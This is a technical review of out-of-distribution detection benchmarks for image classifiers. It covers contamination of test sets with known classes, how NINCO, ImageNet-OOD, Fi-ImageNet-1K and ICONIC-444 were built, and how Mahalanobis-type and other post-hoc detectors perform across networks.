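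The detector's AUROC fell below 50% because the test counted memos as out-of-distribution, even though the document classifier had been trained on memos and the detector had been fitted on them. The detector correctly scored the memos as familiar, and as more typical than the other test documents. People who build near-OOD tests want a class that resembles the known ones, which makes a training class a tempting choice.

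Balachandran replaced the memos with advertisements, which the classifier had never seen, and the AUROC rose to 93.6% without retraining. In a second correction, deleting memos from the training data and training new classifiers raised it to 91.1% on memos. Similar tests with résumés, forms and scientific documents as the deleted class gave AUROCs between 81.8% and 89.1%.

Balachandran contrasts this with the Tübingen audit, which found known objects in the test images, and says the new leak is in the fitting data. But under the no-known-object rule, the memos are also a complete case of categorical contamination, since every OOD test document belonged to a known class.

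This matters for the test Balachandran proposes for detecting such leaks, which flags a setting when a classifier trained with OOD labels separates the two groups almost perfectly (an AUROC of at least 95%) but no ordinary detector exceeds 65%. Across 52 settings with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers, the test flagged 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and one of the 32 settings without a leak.

In 20 of those 32 settings, Balachandran removed the class only from the detector's fitting data and kept the same classifier. The best detector's AUROC rose from 25–78% to 81–100%. Because nothing else changed, this comparison isolates the effect of the fitting data well. However, a detector that flags the class is rejecting images that the classifier was trained to recognise, so a proper OOD test requires retraining the classifier without the class, as in the memo experiment.

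An AUROC below 50% doesn't prove that a test set contains known-class images, because a detector can also rank unfamiliar images above familiar ones when it works poorly with the classifier. In Huang and Li's experiments, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 46.33% on the iNaturalist plants, the least contaminated set in the audit.

Balachandran then applied the test to 24 standard pairs of ID and OOD image collections. It raised one alarm, for a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. Balachandran attributes this alarm to the difficulty of the pair, not to a leak, and concludes that the usual practice of taking OOD images from a different collection does not put OOD classes into the fitting data.

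That conclusion doesn't extend to known objects in the test images. One of the collections, STL-10, shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, so about nine tenths of its images should count as ID for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The test did not flag this overlap because the best detectors reached 77% and 80%. The detectors probably responded to differences in how the two collections look. The 24 pairs also included no ImageNet classifier, and Balachandran leaves the large ImageNet near-OOD sets to later work.

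## Building test sets without known classes

Removing categories by name still left known objects in about a fifth of the Textures images, so anyone who wants a clean test set has to look at the images themselves. Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that this inspection can't be automated for difficult images, because a program that could reliably tell whether a difficult image contains a known object would already be the detector that the test set is meant to help develop. They therefore inspected every image in their own test set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), by eye.

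### How the Tübingen group made NINCO

Each NINCO class began as a base class, meaning all the images with one label in an existing collection or all the images newly downloaded under one name. The group first applied their strict keyword rule to decide whether the whole base class lay outside ImageNet-1K, checking the class against WordNet's definitions and iNaturalist's taxonomy.

They then checked the images one at a time. Because 1,000 class names are hard to keep in mind, the screen showed the five known classes to which a Vision Transformer gave the highest probabilities for that image. They deleted an image if any part of a known object was visible or if they could not tell. They also deleted images that did not show the named thing itself, because many iNaturalist photographs show only an animal's traces or remains. They generally trusted iNaturalist's species labels, since experts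 curate that database, and judged the labels of other images themselves.

This left 5,879 images in 64 classes:

| Source | Classes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Species | 35 | marbled newt, false killer whale, sweet pea |
| Flickr and other websites | 8 | gramophone, fireworks, Hindu temple |
| Food-101, photographs of dishes | 7 | donuts, French fries |
| Caltech-101, a collection of object images | 4 | scissors, pyramid |
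| MyNursingHome, indoor objects | 4 | walker, fire extinguisher |
| Places | 3 | sky, forest path, field road |
| iNaturalist, downloaded directly | 2 | caracal, skipper caterpillar |
| ImageNet-21K | 1 | bagpipe |

Places and Species had the highest shares of known-class images in the group's audit, yet they supply 38 of the test set's 64 classes. A badly contaminated collection can still be a good source if someone checks its images.

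The five suggestions on the screen may have affected which mistakes remain. They remind the inspector of objects that the transformer recognises, so a known object that both the transformer and the inspector missed would stay in the set. Such images would penalise later networks that recognise the object, as objects overlooked in the older sets do. We don't know how many of these images there are.

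The NINCO team cleaned the images themselves, whereas makers of other datasets have mostly hired crowd workers or student labellers. They argue that this let them research every unclear case and decide similar cases consistently. However, the dataset depends on one team's judgement, and the procedure they describe has no second, independent inspection. Because they discarded all unclear images, few disputable ones should remain.

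The choice of classes is a bigger limitation. Bitterwolf and colleagues did not choose them at random, because nobody has a list of everything a classifier might be shown. They looked for varied, challenging classes, and 37 of the 64 are living things. The choice affects the results because error rates vary widely between classes. With the Mahalanobis score on a pretrained Vision Transformer, the FPR is 0% on several classes and 98% on the Galápagos fur seal, and the standard deviation across the 64 classes is about 30 percentage points. If another team drew 64 classes of the same general kind, the same detector's average FPR would have a standard error of about 30/√64, or nearly 4 points. Two detectors tested on the same 64 classes can be compared more precisely than that, but the average FPR is weak evidence of how a detector performs on unknown objects in general.

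### One error rate per class

Bitterwolf and colleagues set the threshold once, on the ID images, and then compute a separate FPR for each of the 64 classes. Their headline number is the plain mean of the 64 values. Pooling all the images gives a different number, because it weights each class by its number of images n_c:

$$\text{mean FPR} = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{c} \text{FPR}_c \qquad\qquad \text{pooled FPR} = \sum_{c} \frac{n_c}{5879}\,\text{FPR}_c$$

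The mean over classes and the pooled figure would agree if all classes were the same size. Most have close to 100 images, but the horse hoof clam has 31 and the two-toed amphiuma, a salamander, has 176. Each class has a weight of 1.6% in the mean, while the clam has 0.5% and the salamander 3.0% in the pooled figure. The same holds for AUROC, where the mean over classes is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than an OOD image drawn by picking a class at random and then an image from it.

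A note in *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.ninco*, from the Python OOD detection library pytorch-ood, warns that metrics over the whole dataset differ slightly from the published ones, which are averaged over classes. The library gives every NINCO image the same label by default, so users get the pooled number unless they keep track of the folders. For the Vision Transformer with the Mahalanobis score, the published mean is 27.5%, and weighting the published class results by class size gives about 26.8%. The pooled figure is lower here because several small classes, including the clam and the Hindu temples, are harder than average for this detector.

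A gap of 0.7 points is small, but it can reverse the order of two nearly tied detectors and complicate comparisons between papers. Rozumnyi and colleagues define FPR as an average over images and leave disputed validation images out of the ID data, so their NINCO results are not quite comparable with those of the Tübingen group.

Neither average reflects how often a real system would encounter a fur seal or a donut. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report the whole distribution of class results. They plot, for each value x, the share of classes on which the detector's FPR is at most x. The area above this curve equals the mean FPR, so the plot shows both the mean and how results vary across classes. For example, suppose one detector has an FPR of 30% on every class, and another has 0% on 70% of the classes and 100% on the rest. Both have a mean FPR of 30%, but the second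 would be ideal if all of a user's unfamiliar images came from the classes with 0% FPR and useless if they all came from the others.

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein also ask for individual class results to be public, and their *NINCO* repository of code and data includes a file with most of their own. Readers can use it to look up one detector's result on one class without running a model. The three authors consider an improvement on most classes better evidence than an improvement in the mean, which might come from fitting a detector to a narrow set of test data.

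Results for individual classes are imprecise, however. The standard error of an FPR is up to 5 points with 100 images and up to 9 points with the 31 clam images. A 10-point difference between two detectors on one class may therefore be noise, but the same difference on most of the 64 classes would not be.

### Synthetic unit tests

Photographs do not cover every input a camera might deliver. Bitterwolf and colleagues added 17 kinds of artificial image, which they call unit tests after the small checks that programmers run on their code. Each test has 400 images with the sizes and file formats of random ImageNet images:

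| Kind | Tests | How they are made |
|---|---|---|
| Raw noise | 3 | random values for every pixel and colour channel |
| Smoothed noise | 4 | blurred noise, rescaled or cut off in different ways |
| Shuffled photographs | 2 | pixels of a validation image in random order, with and without blur |
| Plain colour | 4 | black, white, random greys, random colours |
| Stripes | 4 | three stripes, or 4 to 20 horizontal or vertical ones |

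A detector fails a unit test if its FPR is above 10%, and a good detector should fail none. The group suggests reporting the number of failures next to the NINCO results. They leave the unit tests out of the averages because an average could hide a complete failure. For example, a detector that accepted every black image and rejected all the other test images would average an FPR of only 5.9% over the 17 tests.

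Tests that look redundant can give different results. Some detectors mostly pass the test with random single colours but fail completely on black images. Black is also one of the likelier inputs in practice, since a covered lens or a broken camera can produce it. The 400 black images differ only in size and file format, so they are practically one image after resizing for the network. The test therefore gives only a yes or a no, and the extra copies add no precision.

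The group suggests the 10% limit but leaves users free to set another. With a fixed limit, a detector that accepts 9% of the images in every test passes them all, while one that accepts 11% in a single test and none elsewhere fails that test. Failing is more informative than passing, because a detector can reject a black square without being able to tell a known object from an unknown one.

### Cleaned samples of the older sets

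The group audited samples from eleven older test sets and removed the images that were unclear or contained known classes. They publish the remaining 2,715 images along with NINCO. They recommend that anyone who reports results on one of the original sets also report results on its cleaned sample, so that readers can see whether contamination affects the conclusions.

These samples are small. Only about 150 of the Places images remained, or three per scene category, so the standard error of an FPR on them can reach 4 percentage points. The samples are large enough to show that a large change in measured error comes from contamination, but too small to rank detectors with similar error rates.

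Rozumnyi and colleagues merged the eleven samples into one set called Clean-OOD. Merging gives more weight to the sets from which little was removed. The iNaturalist plants and OpenImage-O contribute up to 770 of the 2,715 images (28%), while Places and Species together contribute at most about 12%. Rozumnyi and colleagues also measured the lowest FPRs on the first two sets, so a good result on Clean-OOD partly reflects how many easy images it has. Averaging the eleven results would weight the sets equally, but would give the noisiest ones more weight than merging does.

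### ImageNet-OOD and the pretraining problem

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built ImageNet-OOD entirely from ImageNet-21K images. They left out every class below "organism" and, according to Rozumnyi and colleagues, also inspected each image for known objects. Krumpl and colleagues report 31,807 images in 637 classes, while Rozumnyi and colleagues report 31,802 images. The five-image difference would change an FPR by less than 0.02 percentage points, too little to affect any result.

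The set is five times as large as NINCO and has ten times as many classes, with about 50 images in each. But it contains no organisms, so it cannot be used to test whether a detector confuses an unfamiliar species with a known one. More than half of NINCO's classes are living things, including some of its hardest. The two sets therefore complement each other, and a detector's rank could reasonably differ between them.

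Krumpl and colleagues object that ImageNet-OOD takes its images from ImageNet-21K, which many current networks train on before ImageNet-1K. Such a network may already have seen the test images, or similar ones, with their labels. Its features may then separate these classes from the known ones because it was trained to classify them. In that case the test measures how well the detector handles objects the network has already learned, and may overestimate how well it handles objects that are new to the network.

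This concern also applies to NINCO, though less directly. Only its bagpipes class comes from ImageNet-21K, but most of its other classes have counterparts there. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked at an ImageNet-21K classifier's eight most common predictions for each NINCO class and found a matching or closely related class for roughly 50 of the 64. Fewer than ten clearly have none, including fireworks and the mbira, a musical instrument.

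They then checked whether networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K gain more on the overlapping classes than on the others, and found no substantial difference. This is mildly reassuring, but there are very few non-overlapping classes, and errors vary so much between classes that the comparison could miss a moderate effect. Even some networks without pretraining performed quite differently on the two groups.

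A detector can fail to reject an unknown class even if its network saw that class in pretraining. For example, an ImageNet-21K classifier labelled 92% of NINCO's photographs of the Galápagos fur seal "fur seal" and only 6% "sea lion", which is a known class. But a Vision Transformer pretrained on the same collection accepted 98% of the photographs as known when used with the Mahalanobis score.

How much the overlap matters depends on the comparison. Two detectors applied to the same pretrained network benefit roughly equally, though some scores may use the pretrained features more than others. Comparing a pretrained network with one trained only on ImageNet-1K is riskier, since the pretrained network's lower error may come from having seen the test classes in pretraining. The problem is not limited to ImageNet-21K. DINOv3, one of the networks that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested, learned from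 about 1.7 billion unlabelled images, so it is hard to be sure that any object in a public test set is new to it.

### Unknown objects inside the validation set

Rozumnyi and colleagues raise another possible weakness of NINCO and ImageNet-OOD. The OOD images in both test sets came from a different process than the ImageNet-1K images, so they may differ from the ID images in style as well as content. This seems more likely for NINCO, which includes nursing-home interiors and pictures of dishes, than for ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from the larger ImageNet collection that also contains ImageNet-1K's classes.

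NINCO's class results partly test whether detectors can reject Food-101 photographs by their style alone. If they could, all seven Food-101 classes in NINCO should be easy. The pretrained Vision Transformer with the Mahalanobis score accepted only 3% of the French fries, but 84% of the donuts and 73% of the chicken quesadillas. Style alone was therefore not enough for this detector to reject the dishes, although it may have helped with some other classes.

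Fi-ImageNet-1K, which Rozumnyi and colleagues presented in September 2026, avoids the problem by taking its OOD images from the ImageNet validation set. The candidates were the 2,597 images that ReImageNet, an earlier relabelling project, had left without a class. Most of these were flagged "uncertain", which does not necessarily mean that they show something unknown.

For each image the annotators had five kinds of evidence:

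- a description by GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model that also takes images, which could name a known class or anything else;
- a reverse image search, to find the photograph's original source or similar pictures;
- the original ImageNet label;
- the known classes that a model trained on images and text ranked closest to the image;
- the classes to which ReImageNet's annotators had often moved other images with the same original label.

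One photograph labelled "electric ray" actually showed a Denison barb, a freshwater fish. The annotators had to compare it with every known class in the last two lists before counting it as OOD.

The annotation had three stages. Two annotators first judged every image independently as OOD, ID or ambiguous, and proposed a label if they chose OOD. Where they agreed, the verdict was final. Where they disagreed, a third annotator joined them and the three reviewed the image together. If they could not reach a consensus, they marked the image as ambiguous. The results were as follows:

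| ReImageNet's flag | Images | OOD | ID | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 2,123 | 450 | 765 | 908 |
| No ImageNet-1K class | 474 | 205 | 197 | 72 |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 | 962 | 980 |

The 655 OOD images form the test set. Rozumnyi and colleagues returned the 962 ID images to the ID data and left out the 980 ambiguous ones, so their ID set has 48,365 images. This procedure depends less on one person's view than NINCO's because annotators first judged images independently and consensus was required, although all the annotators worked for the same project.

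The 655 images cover 522 classes, so most classes have only one image, which is too few for per-class results. The full set is large enough to estimate an overall FPR with a standard error below 2 percentage points. In 358 of the images, the object is closely related to the class in the original label, such as another breed of dog or a nearly identical instrument.

These images are difficult because each one got past the people who originally checked ImageNet's labels, so the set concentrates on objects that people had mistaken for a known class. Its error rates exceed 50% for every combination of network and detector that Rozumnyi and colleagues tried, but they apply to these borderline cases, not to ordinary unfamiliar photographs. The selection also made the set easier in one way, since the annotators kept only images whose object they could name and discarded more ambiguous images than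 they kept.

ImageNet's makers collected the training images in much the same way as the validation images, so the training set probably contains similar mistakes, including some other fish labelled "electric ray". A classifier trained on such labels learns to accept these images, and a detector that accepts the Denison barb may be reflecting that training. Under the statistical definition of "distribution", the mislabelled images are in-distribution because they came from the same process as the rest. They are OOD only in what they show. Nobody appears to have measured how much of the error on Fi-ImageNet-1K comes from mislabelled training images. One could test this by removing them and retraining the classifier.

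Other researchers cannot yet check the selection, because Rozumnyi and colleagues plan to release the images once their paper is accepted.

### A collection made for the purpose

For ICONIC-444, published in January 2026, Krumpl and colleagues took new pictures that each show only one object, rather than searching existing photographs for known objects. The dataset has 3,132,406 images in 444 classes, of which 387 are foods, such as almonds and varieties of wheat, and 57 are other materials, such as glass and stones.

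The team used a prototype of an industrial sorting machine. A vibrating conveyor separates the items and feeds them onto a chute, and a camera photographs each one in free fall against a blue background. A program then cuts out the single object. This keeps other objects out of the background, whereas a photograph of the sky might include an aeroplane. The team handled one class at a time, cleaned the machine after every run, and photographed each item only once.

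Wrong images in the batch can still cause mistakes. The team looked for images with an unusual size, colour or distance from other images of the class, and inspected the suspicious ones by hand. They also trained classifiers on half of the data in related classes and checked the images that the classifiers mislabelled in the other half.

To estimate the remaining error, people who had not worked on the collection inspected 144 images from each class, 63,936 in all, and found unexpected objects in 25 of them, or 0.04% (95% interval roughly 0.025% to 0.06%). Most of these objects were natural debris, such as pieces of dried fruit skin. The inspectors can't tell breeds of wheat apart, so they would not notice if two breeds were mixed up. For those classes, the team relies on the quality controls of the growers who supplied the grain.

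When classes are recorded one at a time, a classifier could recognise the recording run instead of the object if the light or camera changed between runs. Krumpl and colleagues tested this on the seven almond classes by painting over the objects and training a network on the background alone. It was 18.8% accurate, which they consider guessing, compared with about 95% for a network trained on the original images, so the background contains little information about the class. The test does not rule out small differences in brightness or colour on the objects themselves, and it compared known classes with one another, not with the OOD classes.

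Krumpl and colleagues define four sets of known classes: 7 kinds of almond, 12 of wheat, 29 of seeds and kernels, and 324 of undamaged food. For each set, the other food classes are near-OOD and the non-food classes are far-OOD, with 500 test images per class. They reserve six non-food classes for tuning detectors. They also add photographs from ImageNet, iNaturalist, Places and Textures, and 25 kinds of synthetic image. They trained their two main networks only on ICONIC-444, so the pretraining concern does not apply to those results.

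The style concern still applies to the images from outside the machine, because an ordinary photograph looks nothing like an object on a blue background. It also applies to some of the non-food images. The team calibrated the camera for food, so glass and other materials can come out over- or underexposed. They accept this as realistic, since a food-sorting machine would photograph a piece of glass the same way. That is a fair argument for a sorting plant, but a low error on such images doesn't show that a detector recognises unfamiliar objects when their style and exposure match those of the food images.

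The classes also follow a different definition of what is known. The team drilled, broke, painted or burned items to make 53 classes of damaged goods. These count as OOD in the task with 324 food classes, because the factory's sorting machine should reject damaged items. A piece of pasta with a hole drilled in it is therefore OOD, although under the no-known-object rule it would be ID because it is still pasta.

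Krumpl and colleagues also propose measuring the error at the threshold that accepts 99% of ID images, because a plant that throws away 5% of its good products would lose too much. This requires many ID images, and they describe ICONIC-444 as the first collection with enough. Its larger tasks do have enough, with around 100,000 ID test images. The almond task has only about 2,700, so its threshold depends on the lowest 27 scores, compared with 500 for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

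## What post-hoc detectors respond to on clean tests

On a test set without known objects, every image a detector accepts is an error, so the results show directly which unknown images it classifies as known. In 2023, Bitterwolf and colleagues tested eleven post-hoc detectors with 26 networks on NINCO. The best combination used the Mahalanobis score, and versions of that score still lead many comparisons in 2026.

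### The Mahalanobis score and two corrections

Let h be the features of an image x. With N training images, N_c of them in class c, the class averages and the covariance matrix, which records the spread around them, are:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} h_i \qquad\qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(h_i-\mu_c)(h_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

The score is then:

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

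If the features of every class followed a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, this score would rank images by their probability density under the best-fitting class.

Ren and colleagues proposed the relative Mahalanobis score in 2021 to improve detection of near-OOD images. It also fits one Gaussian distribution, with average μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, to all training images regardless of class, and subtracts the distance to that:

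$$S_{\text{rel}}(x) = -\min_c\left[(h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c) - (h-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(h-\mu_0)\right]$$

The subtracted distance is the same for every class, so it does not change which class is nearest. The score measures how much better the nearest class fits an image than the training set as a whole does.

*Mahalanobis++* (2025), by Müller and Hein of the Tübingen group, changes the features instead of the formula. It divides each feature vector by its length, computes the class averages and the covariance from these normalised vectors, and scores a test image in the same way:

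$$S_{++}(x) = -\min_c\,(z-\tilde\mu_c)^\top\tilde\Sigma^{-1}(z-\tilde\mu_c), \qquad z = \frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert_2}$$

The ordinary score can depend strongly on the length of the feature vector, and unknown images with short vectors go undetected. In an invented example with two features, two equally large classes have averages (4, 1) and (1, 4), and features spread around each average with variance 1 in every direction. The overall average is (2.5, 2.5), and the overall variance is 5.5 along the line joining the two classes and 1 across it.

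| Image | Features | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown object, weak response | (0.5, 0.5) | −12.5 | −4.5 |
| Known object, very strong response | (8, 2) | −17.0 | −1.2 |

The Mahalanobis score ranks the unknown object higher, although the known object's features point in exactly the same direction as its class average. After normalisation, the known object lies almost on its class average and the unknown one is well away from both, so Mahalanobis++ ranks them correctly. A known image as far out as (8, 2) would be very rare if the features were Gaussian, but *Mahalanobis++* reports that raw features fit that assumption less well than normalised ones.

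The relative score also gets this pair right, but it does not reflect how far an image lies from all the classes in a direction that does not distinguish them. For example, an image with features (100, 100) also scores exactly −4.5, although its ordinary Mahalanobis score is about −19,000. The image deviates only in a direction where the variance within classes equals the overall variance, so the two distances grow together and cancel.

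### Eleven detectors on NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested six detectors besides maximum softmax probability, Max-Logit, energy and the two older Mahalanobis scores. ViM computes an extra logit from the size of the part of an image's features that lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data. A higher softmax probability for that logit gives a lower score. KNN normalises the features and uses the distance to the 1,000th nearest training image. ReAct cuts off large activations and then computes the energy score. Cosine uses the angle between an image's features and the closest class average, and relative cosine applies a softmax to the cosine similarities with the class averages. KL-Matching compares the class probabilities with typical probabilities for each class.

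The table gives the mean FPR (%) over the 64 NINCO classes for five of the networks. ConvNeXt is a recent convolutional network, and DeiT3 is a Vision Transformer trained with a different recipe.

| Network | Pretraining | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | ViM | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | ImageNet-21K | 51.9 | 36.9 | 27.5 | 31.2 | 32.6 | 46.0 |
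| DeiT3 | ImageNet-21K | 61.8 | 56.3 | 53.9 | 48.8 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| ConvNeXt | ImageNet-21K | 47.2 | 43.3 | 49.6 | 42.4 | 41.5 | 44.2 |
| ConvNeXt | none | 64.7 | 89.1 | 65.8 | 60.6 | 65.4 | 61.3 |
| ResNet-50 | none | 72.4 | 77.9 | 85.9 | 69.5 | 78.6 | 63.0 |

The Mahalanobis score halves the baseline's error on the Vision Transformer and raises it by 13 points on the ResNet-50. A paper that tested only one of these networks could have reported either result as the typical one. Counting the networks on which each detector has a lower mean FPR than maximum softmax probability shows how widespread this is:

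| Detector | Pretrained on ImageNet-21K (9) | ImageNet-1K only (12) | All networks (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 8 | 11 | 23 |
| Relative cosine | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 7 | 11 | 22 |
| ViM | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| Max-Logit | 9 | 3 | 16 |
| Mahalanobis | 6 | 7 | 15 |
| Energy | 8 | 1 | 11 |
| KNN | 3 | 3 | 10 |

Only the two cosine scores and relative Mahalanobis beat the baseline with any consistency, even counting very small wins. KNN uses normalised features, as the cosine scores do, and still does badly, so normalising alone does not make a good detector. Energy improved on the baseline for eight of the nine networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but for only one of the twelve trained on ImageNet-1K alone. The remaining five networks had other kinds of pretraining.

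Pretraining also changes how detection relates to accuracy. With maximum softmax probability as the score, FPR fell roughly linearly as network accuracy rose. This relation disappears when each network is paired with its best detector. The twelve networks without pretraining then have FPRs between 53.7% and 64.1%, although their accuracies range from 77.7% to 85.1%. The nine networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K have FPRs between 27.5% and 53.2%. Their best detectors all use the features, which suggests that pretraining improves the features for detection beyond what it adds to accuracy.

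But how a network learns from the extra data also matters. The Vision Transformer and DeiT3 in the table both have about 87 million parameters and were pretrained on ImageNet-21K. DeiT3 is slightly more accurate, yet its Mahalanobis FPR is 53.9%, compared with 27.5% for the Vision Transformer. So exposure to the NINCO classes during pretraining can't fully explain the good results.

Even the best detector accepted most of the images in some NINCO classes. It accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals and 84% of the donuts, which the classifier mostly took for sea lions and bagels. It also accepted 91% of the cat-faced spiders, which the classifier confused with barn spiders, and 69% of the spaghetti bolognese images, which the classifier confused with carbonara. Other scores on the same Vision Transformer don't help much. Maximum softmax probability accepted every fur seal, and ViM had the lowest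 FPR on that class, at 76%.

On the Vision Transformer, Max-Logit matches the baseline on hard classes, where FPRs are high, so its better average comes mainly from classes that were already fairly easy. The Mahalanobis scores and ViM improve on the baseline across the whole range of difficulty.

The mistakes also depend on the network. With the Mahalanobis score, the Vision Transformer accepted 8% of the long-tailed silverfish as in-distribution, and the pretrained ConvNeXt accepted 92%. For gramophones, the figures were 0% and 88%, but maximum softmax probability on the same ConvNeXt rejected every gramophone. So a network can make an uncertain prediction for an unknown object even when the object's features are typical by the Mahalanobis score.

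### Black, white and grey images

The artificial unit tests exposed much cruder failures. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested a ConvNeXt with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining, and the Mahalanobis score and ViM accepted every black, white and grey image on both networks. Without pretraining, they also accepted every image with a single random colour. With pretraining, the Mahalanobis score accepted only 2.8% of these. Maximum softmax probability and cosine rejected all of these images on both networks, but without pretraining they had FPRs of 60.5% and 27.5%, respectively, on horizontal stripes.

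Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis and ViM each failed several unit tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks, while the two cosine scores each did so on 7. The first three scores gave trustworthy results on the plain images only with the Vision Transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the BiT networks (larger relatives of ResNet) and one pretrained EfficientNet. The transformer that did best on NINCO passed all seven tests the paper tabulates for it, including the black, white and grey images.

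A detector that rejects most unknown animals can still accept a black square, possibly because the square's feature vector is short. A plain image has no edges or textures, so it may activate the network only weakly and land near the middle of the feature space, where the nearest class average is not very far away. This would affect angle-based detectors much less, which fits the lower failure counts of the cosine scores. The relative score may fail for the other reason in the example above, because it does not penalize an image for being far from all classes in a shared direction.

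Both explanations are conjectures. Comparing the feature vector lengths of black images and photographs would test the first. If that explanation is right, Mahalanobis++ should reject many of the plain images that the ordinary score accepts on the same network.

A detector with a low mean FPR on photographs can still do poorly on the unit tests. Relative Mahalanobis, for example, was among the most reliable detectors on NINCO but among the worst on these tests.

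### A stronger network in 2026

Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 post-hoc detectors on EVA02-L, a transformer with 305 million parameters. It first learned without labels by predicting masked parts of images, and then trained on ImageNet-21K and ImageNet-1K. For each test set, they reported the best detector:

| Test set | Best FPR | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-OOD | 12.2% | Mahalanobis++ |
| NINCO | 16.9% | Mahalanobis++ |
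| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | NECO |
| Fi-ImageNet-1K | 65.0% | Mahalanobis++ |

NECO compares the size of the features inside the main subspace of the training data with their total size. The detector in each row was chosen using the test results, so the figures are somewhat optimistic estimates of what a developer would get by choosing a detector in advance.

On NINCO, 16.9% is a large improvement on the 27.5% that the best combination reached in 2023, so results from that year no longer describe the state of the art. The two figures are averaged differently, but this accounts for less than one point of the gap. A better network, better detectors and more attempts at choosing a detector probably all contributed.

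Detectors have much more room for improvement on Fi-ImageNet-1K. Across the eight networks that Rozumnyi and colleagues fine-tuned or used with a classifier for ImageNet-1K, the best detector's FPR ranged from 64.4% for DINOv3 to 80.2% for a ResNet-50. Mahalanobis++ or its relative version had the lowest FPR on six of the eight. The best detector beat the runner-up by only 2.1 points on the ResNet-50 and 2.8 points on DINOv3. The standard error is nearly 2 points, so the order of the leading detectors is uncertain, and DINOv3 and EVA02-L are effectively tied.

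These results partly support the claim in *Mahalanobis++* that normalisation improves detection consistently across networks and test sets and beats KNN and cosine in every case considered. Rozumnyi's group, which did not help develop the method, found it or its relative version near the top with most of their networks. But a different detector did best on ImageNet-OOD, and the gains on the hardest images were marginal.

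### Accuracy, training recipes and the choice of detector

The ImageNet-1K-only networks in the 2023 experiments differ in architecture and size as well as in training, so it's hard to tell why a detector works with one and fails with another. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) kept the architecture fixed and tested 21 post-hoc detectors on ResNet-50 networks that had learned the same ImageNet classes with different training recipes. The figures below come from a longer version of the paper, which gives 56 networks rather than the 54 in the conference abstract. The recipes include strong image distortions, training on deliberately manipulated images (adversarial training), learning without labels before training the final classifier, and the improved schedules that have raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 over the years.

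Averaged over all detectors, the common assumption that more accurate classifiers detect unknown images better held only up to 76.19% accuracy, the level of the original recipe. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 up to that level and −0.082, a very slight decline, above it. The networks below that level are mostly adversarially trained, so the positive correlation is little help in choosing between two ordinary networks. In the accuracy range that developers care about, a more accurate network may or may not detect unknown images better.

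Detectors varied widely around these averages. SCALE, which rescales the last-layer activations, and ReAct lost a lot of AUROC on the more accurate networks, while GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers, hardly changed. Krumpl and colleagues attribute this to strong regularisation, which compresses the features and narrows the range of the largest logits, so known and unknown images overlap more. Methods that depend on the size of particular activations are affected most. This is consistent with an extreme case in the 2023 tests, where ReAct had an FPR of 97.4% on NINCO with a ResNet-50 whose accuracy was 80.4%, well above what the original recipe reaches.

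The kind of unknown image (near, far, extreme or synthetic) explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the particular pairing of network and detector explained 21%, more than either the network or the detector alone. SCALE had the best average rank across the networks, 5.15 out of 21, but its rank varied widely. GRAM averaged 6.54 and varied much less. Several leading detectors, including SCALE, ASH and ReAct, gave their best or nearly best results on the original ResNet-50, the network researchers usually use to develop such methods.

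Not all of these results come from clean tests. In the Tübingen audit, two of the eight test collections, SSB-hard and Textures, contained many known-class images. Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing, includes sandals, which are also an ImageNet-1K class, so a detector that accepts a sandal is right under the no-known-object rule. The comparison between recipes probably still holds, because every network was tested on the same images and the rise and fall appeared in all four kinds of test, but the exact ranks are less certain.

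*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) independently supports the main conclusion on smaller images. The study compared detectors on classifiers for CIFAR and Tiny-ImageNet, and measured the geometry of each network's features, such as how tightly the training images cluster around their class averages. The same detectors tended to work best on networks with similar geometry (correlations between 0.37 and 0.70). The study then used the geometry of one type of network to choose a shortlist of detectors for another, without using any unknown images. The shortlist reduced the shortfall from the best available detector by 55% to 80%, compared with always using the strongest single detector. If this also works for ImageNet networks, developers could choose a detector that suits their own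 network instead of the one that ranks first on a benchmark with another network.

### Changed style or new class

Gains on one test fail to carry over to another, possibly because newer detectors respond mainly to how an image looks. To examine this, Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD, whose images should differ from the known ones in content and little else. To study changes in appearance instead, they used datasets that show known classes in another form: ImageNet-R (renditions such as drawings and sculptures), ImageNet-Sketch, and ImageNet-C (blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted photographs).

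The researchers first tried to compare changes of equal size. They used a separate network, trained without labels on a different photograph collection, to measure the distance from each test image to the closest ImageNet-1K image. They then divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by this distance, and measured how well a ResNet-50 with each detector separated every group from the known images. At similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct detected the renditions in ImageNet-R more easily than the new classes in ImageNet-OOD. In a regression that accounted for distance, the 95% confidence intervals of the two datasets' intercepts did not overlap for any of the three detectors.

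This is reasonable evidence, but the distance measure is open to question. Two images at the same distance according to one network may not have changed equally in a more general sense, and a network trained without labels may give a new class less weight than a person would.

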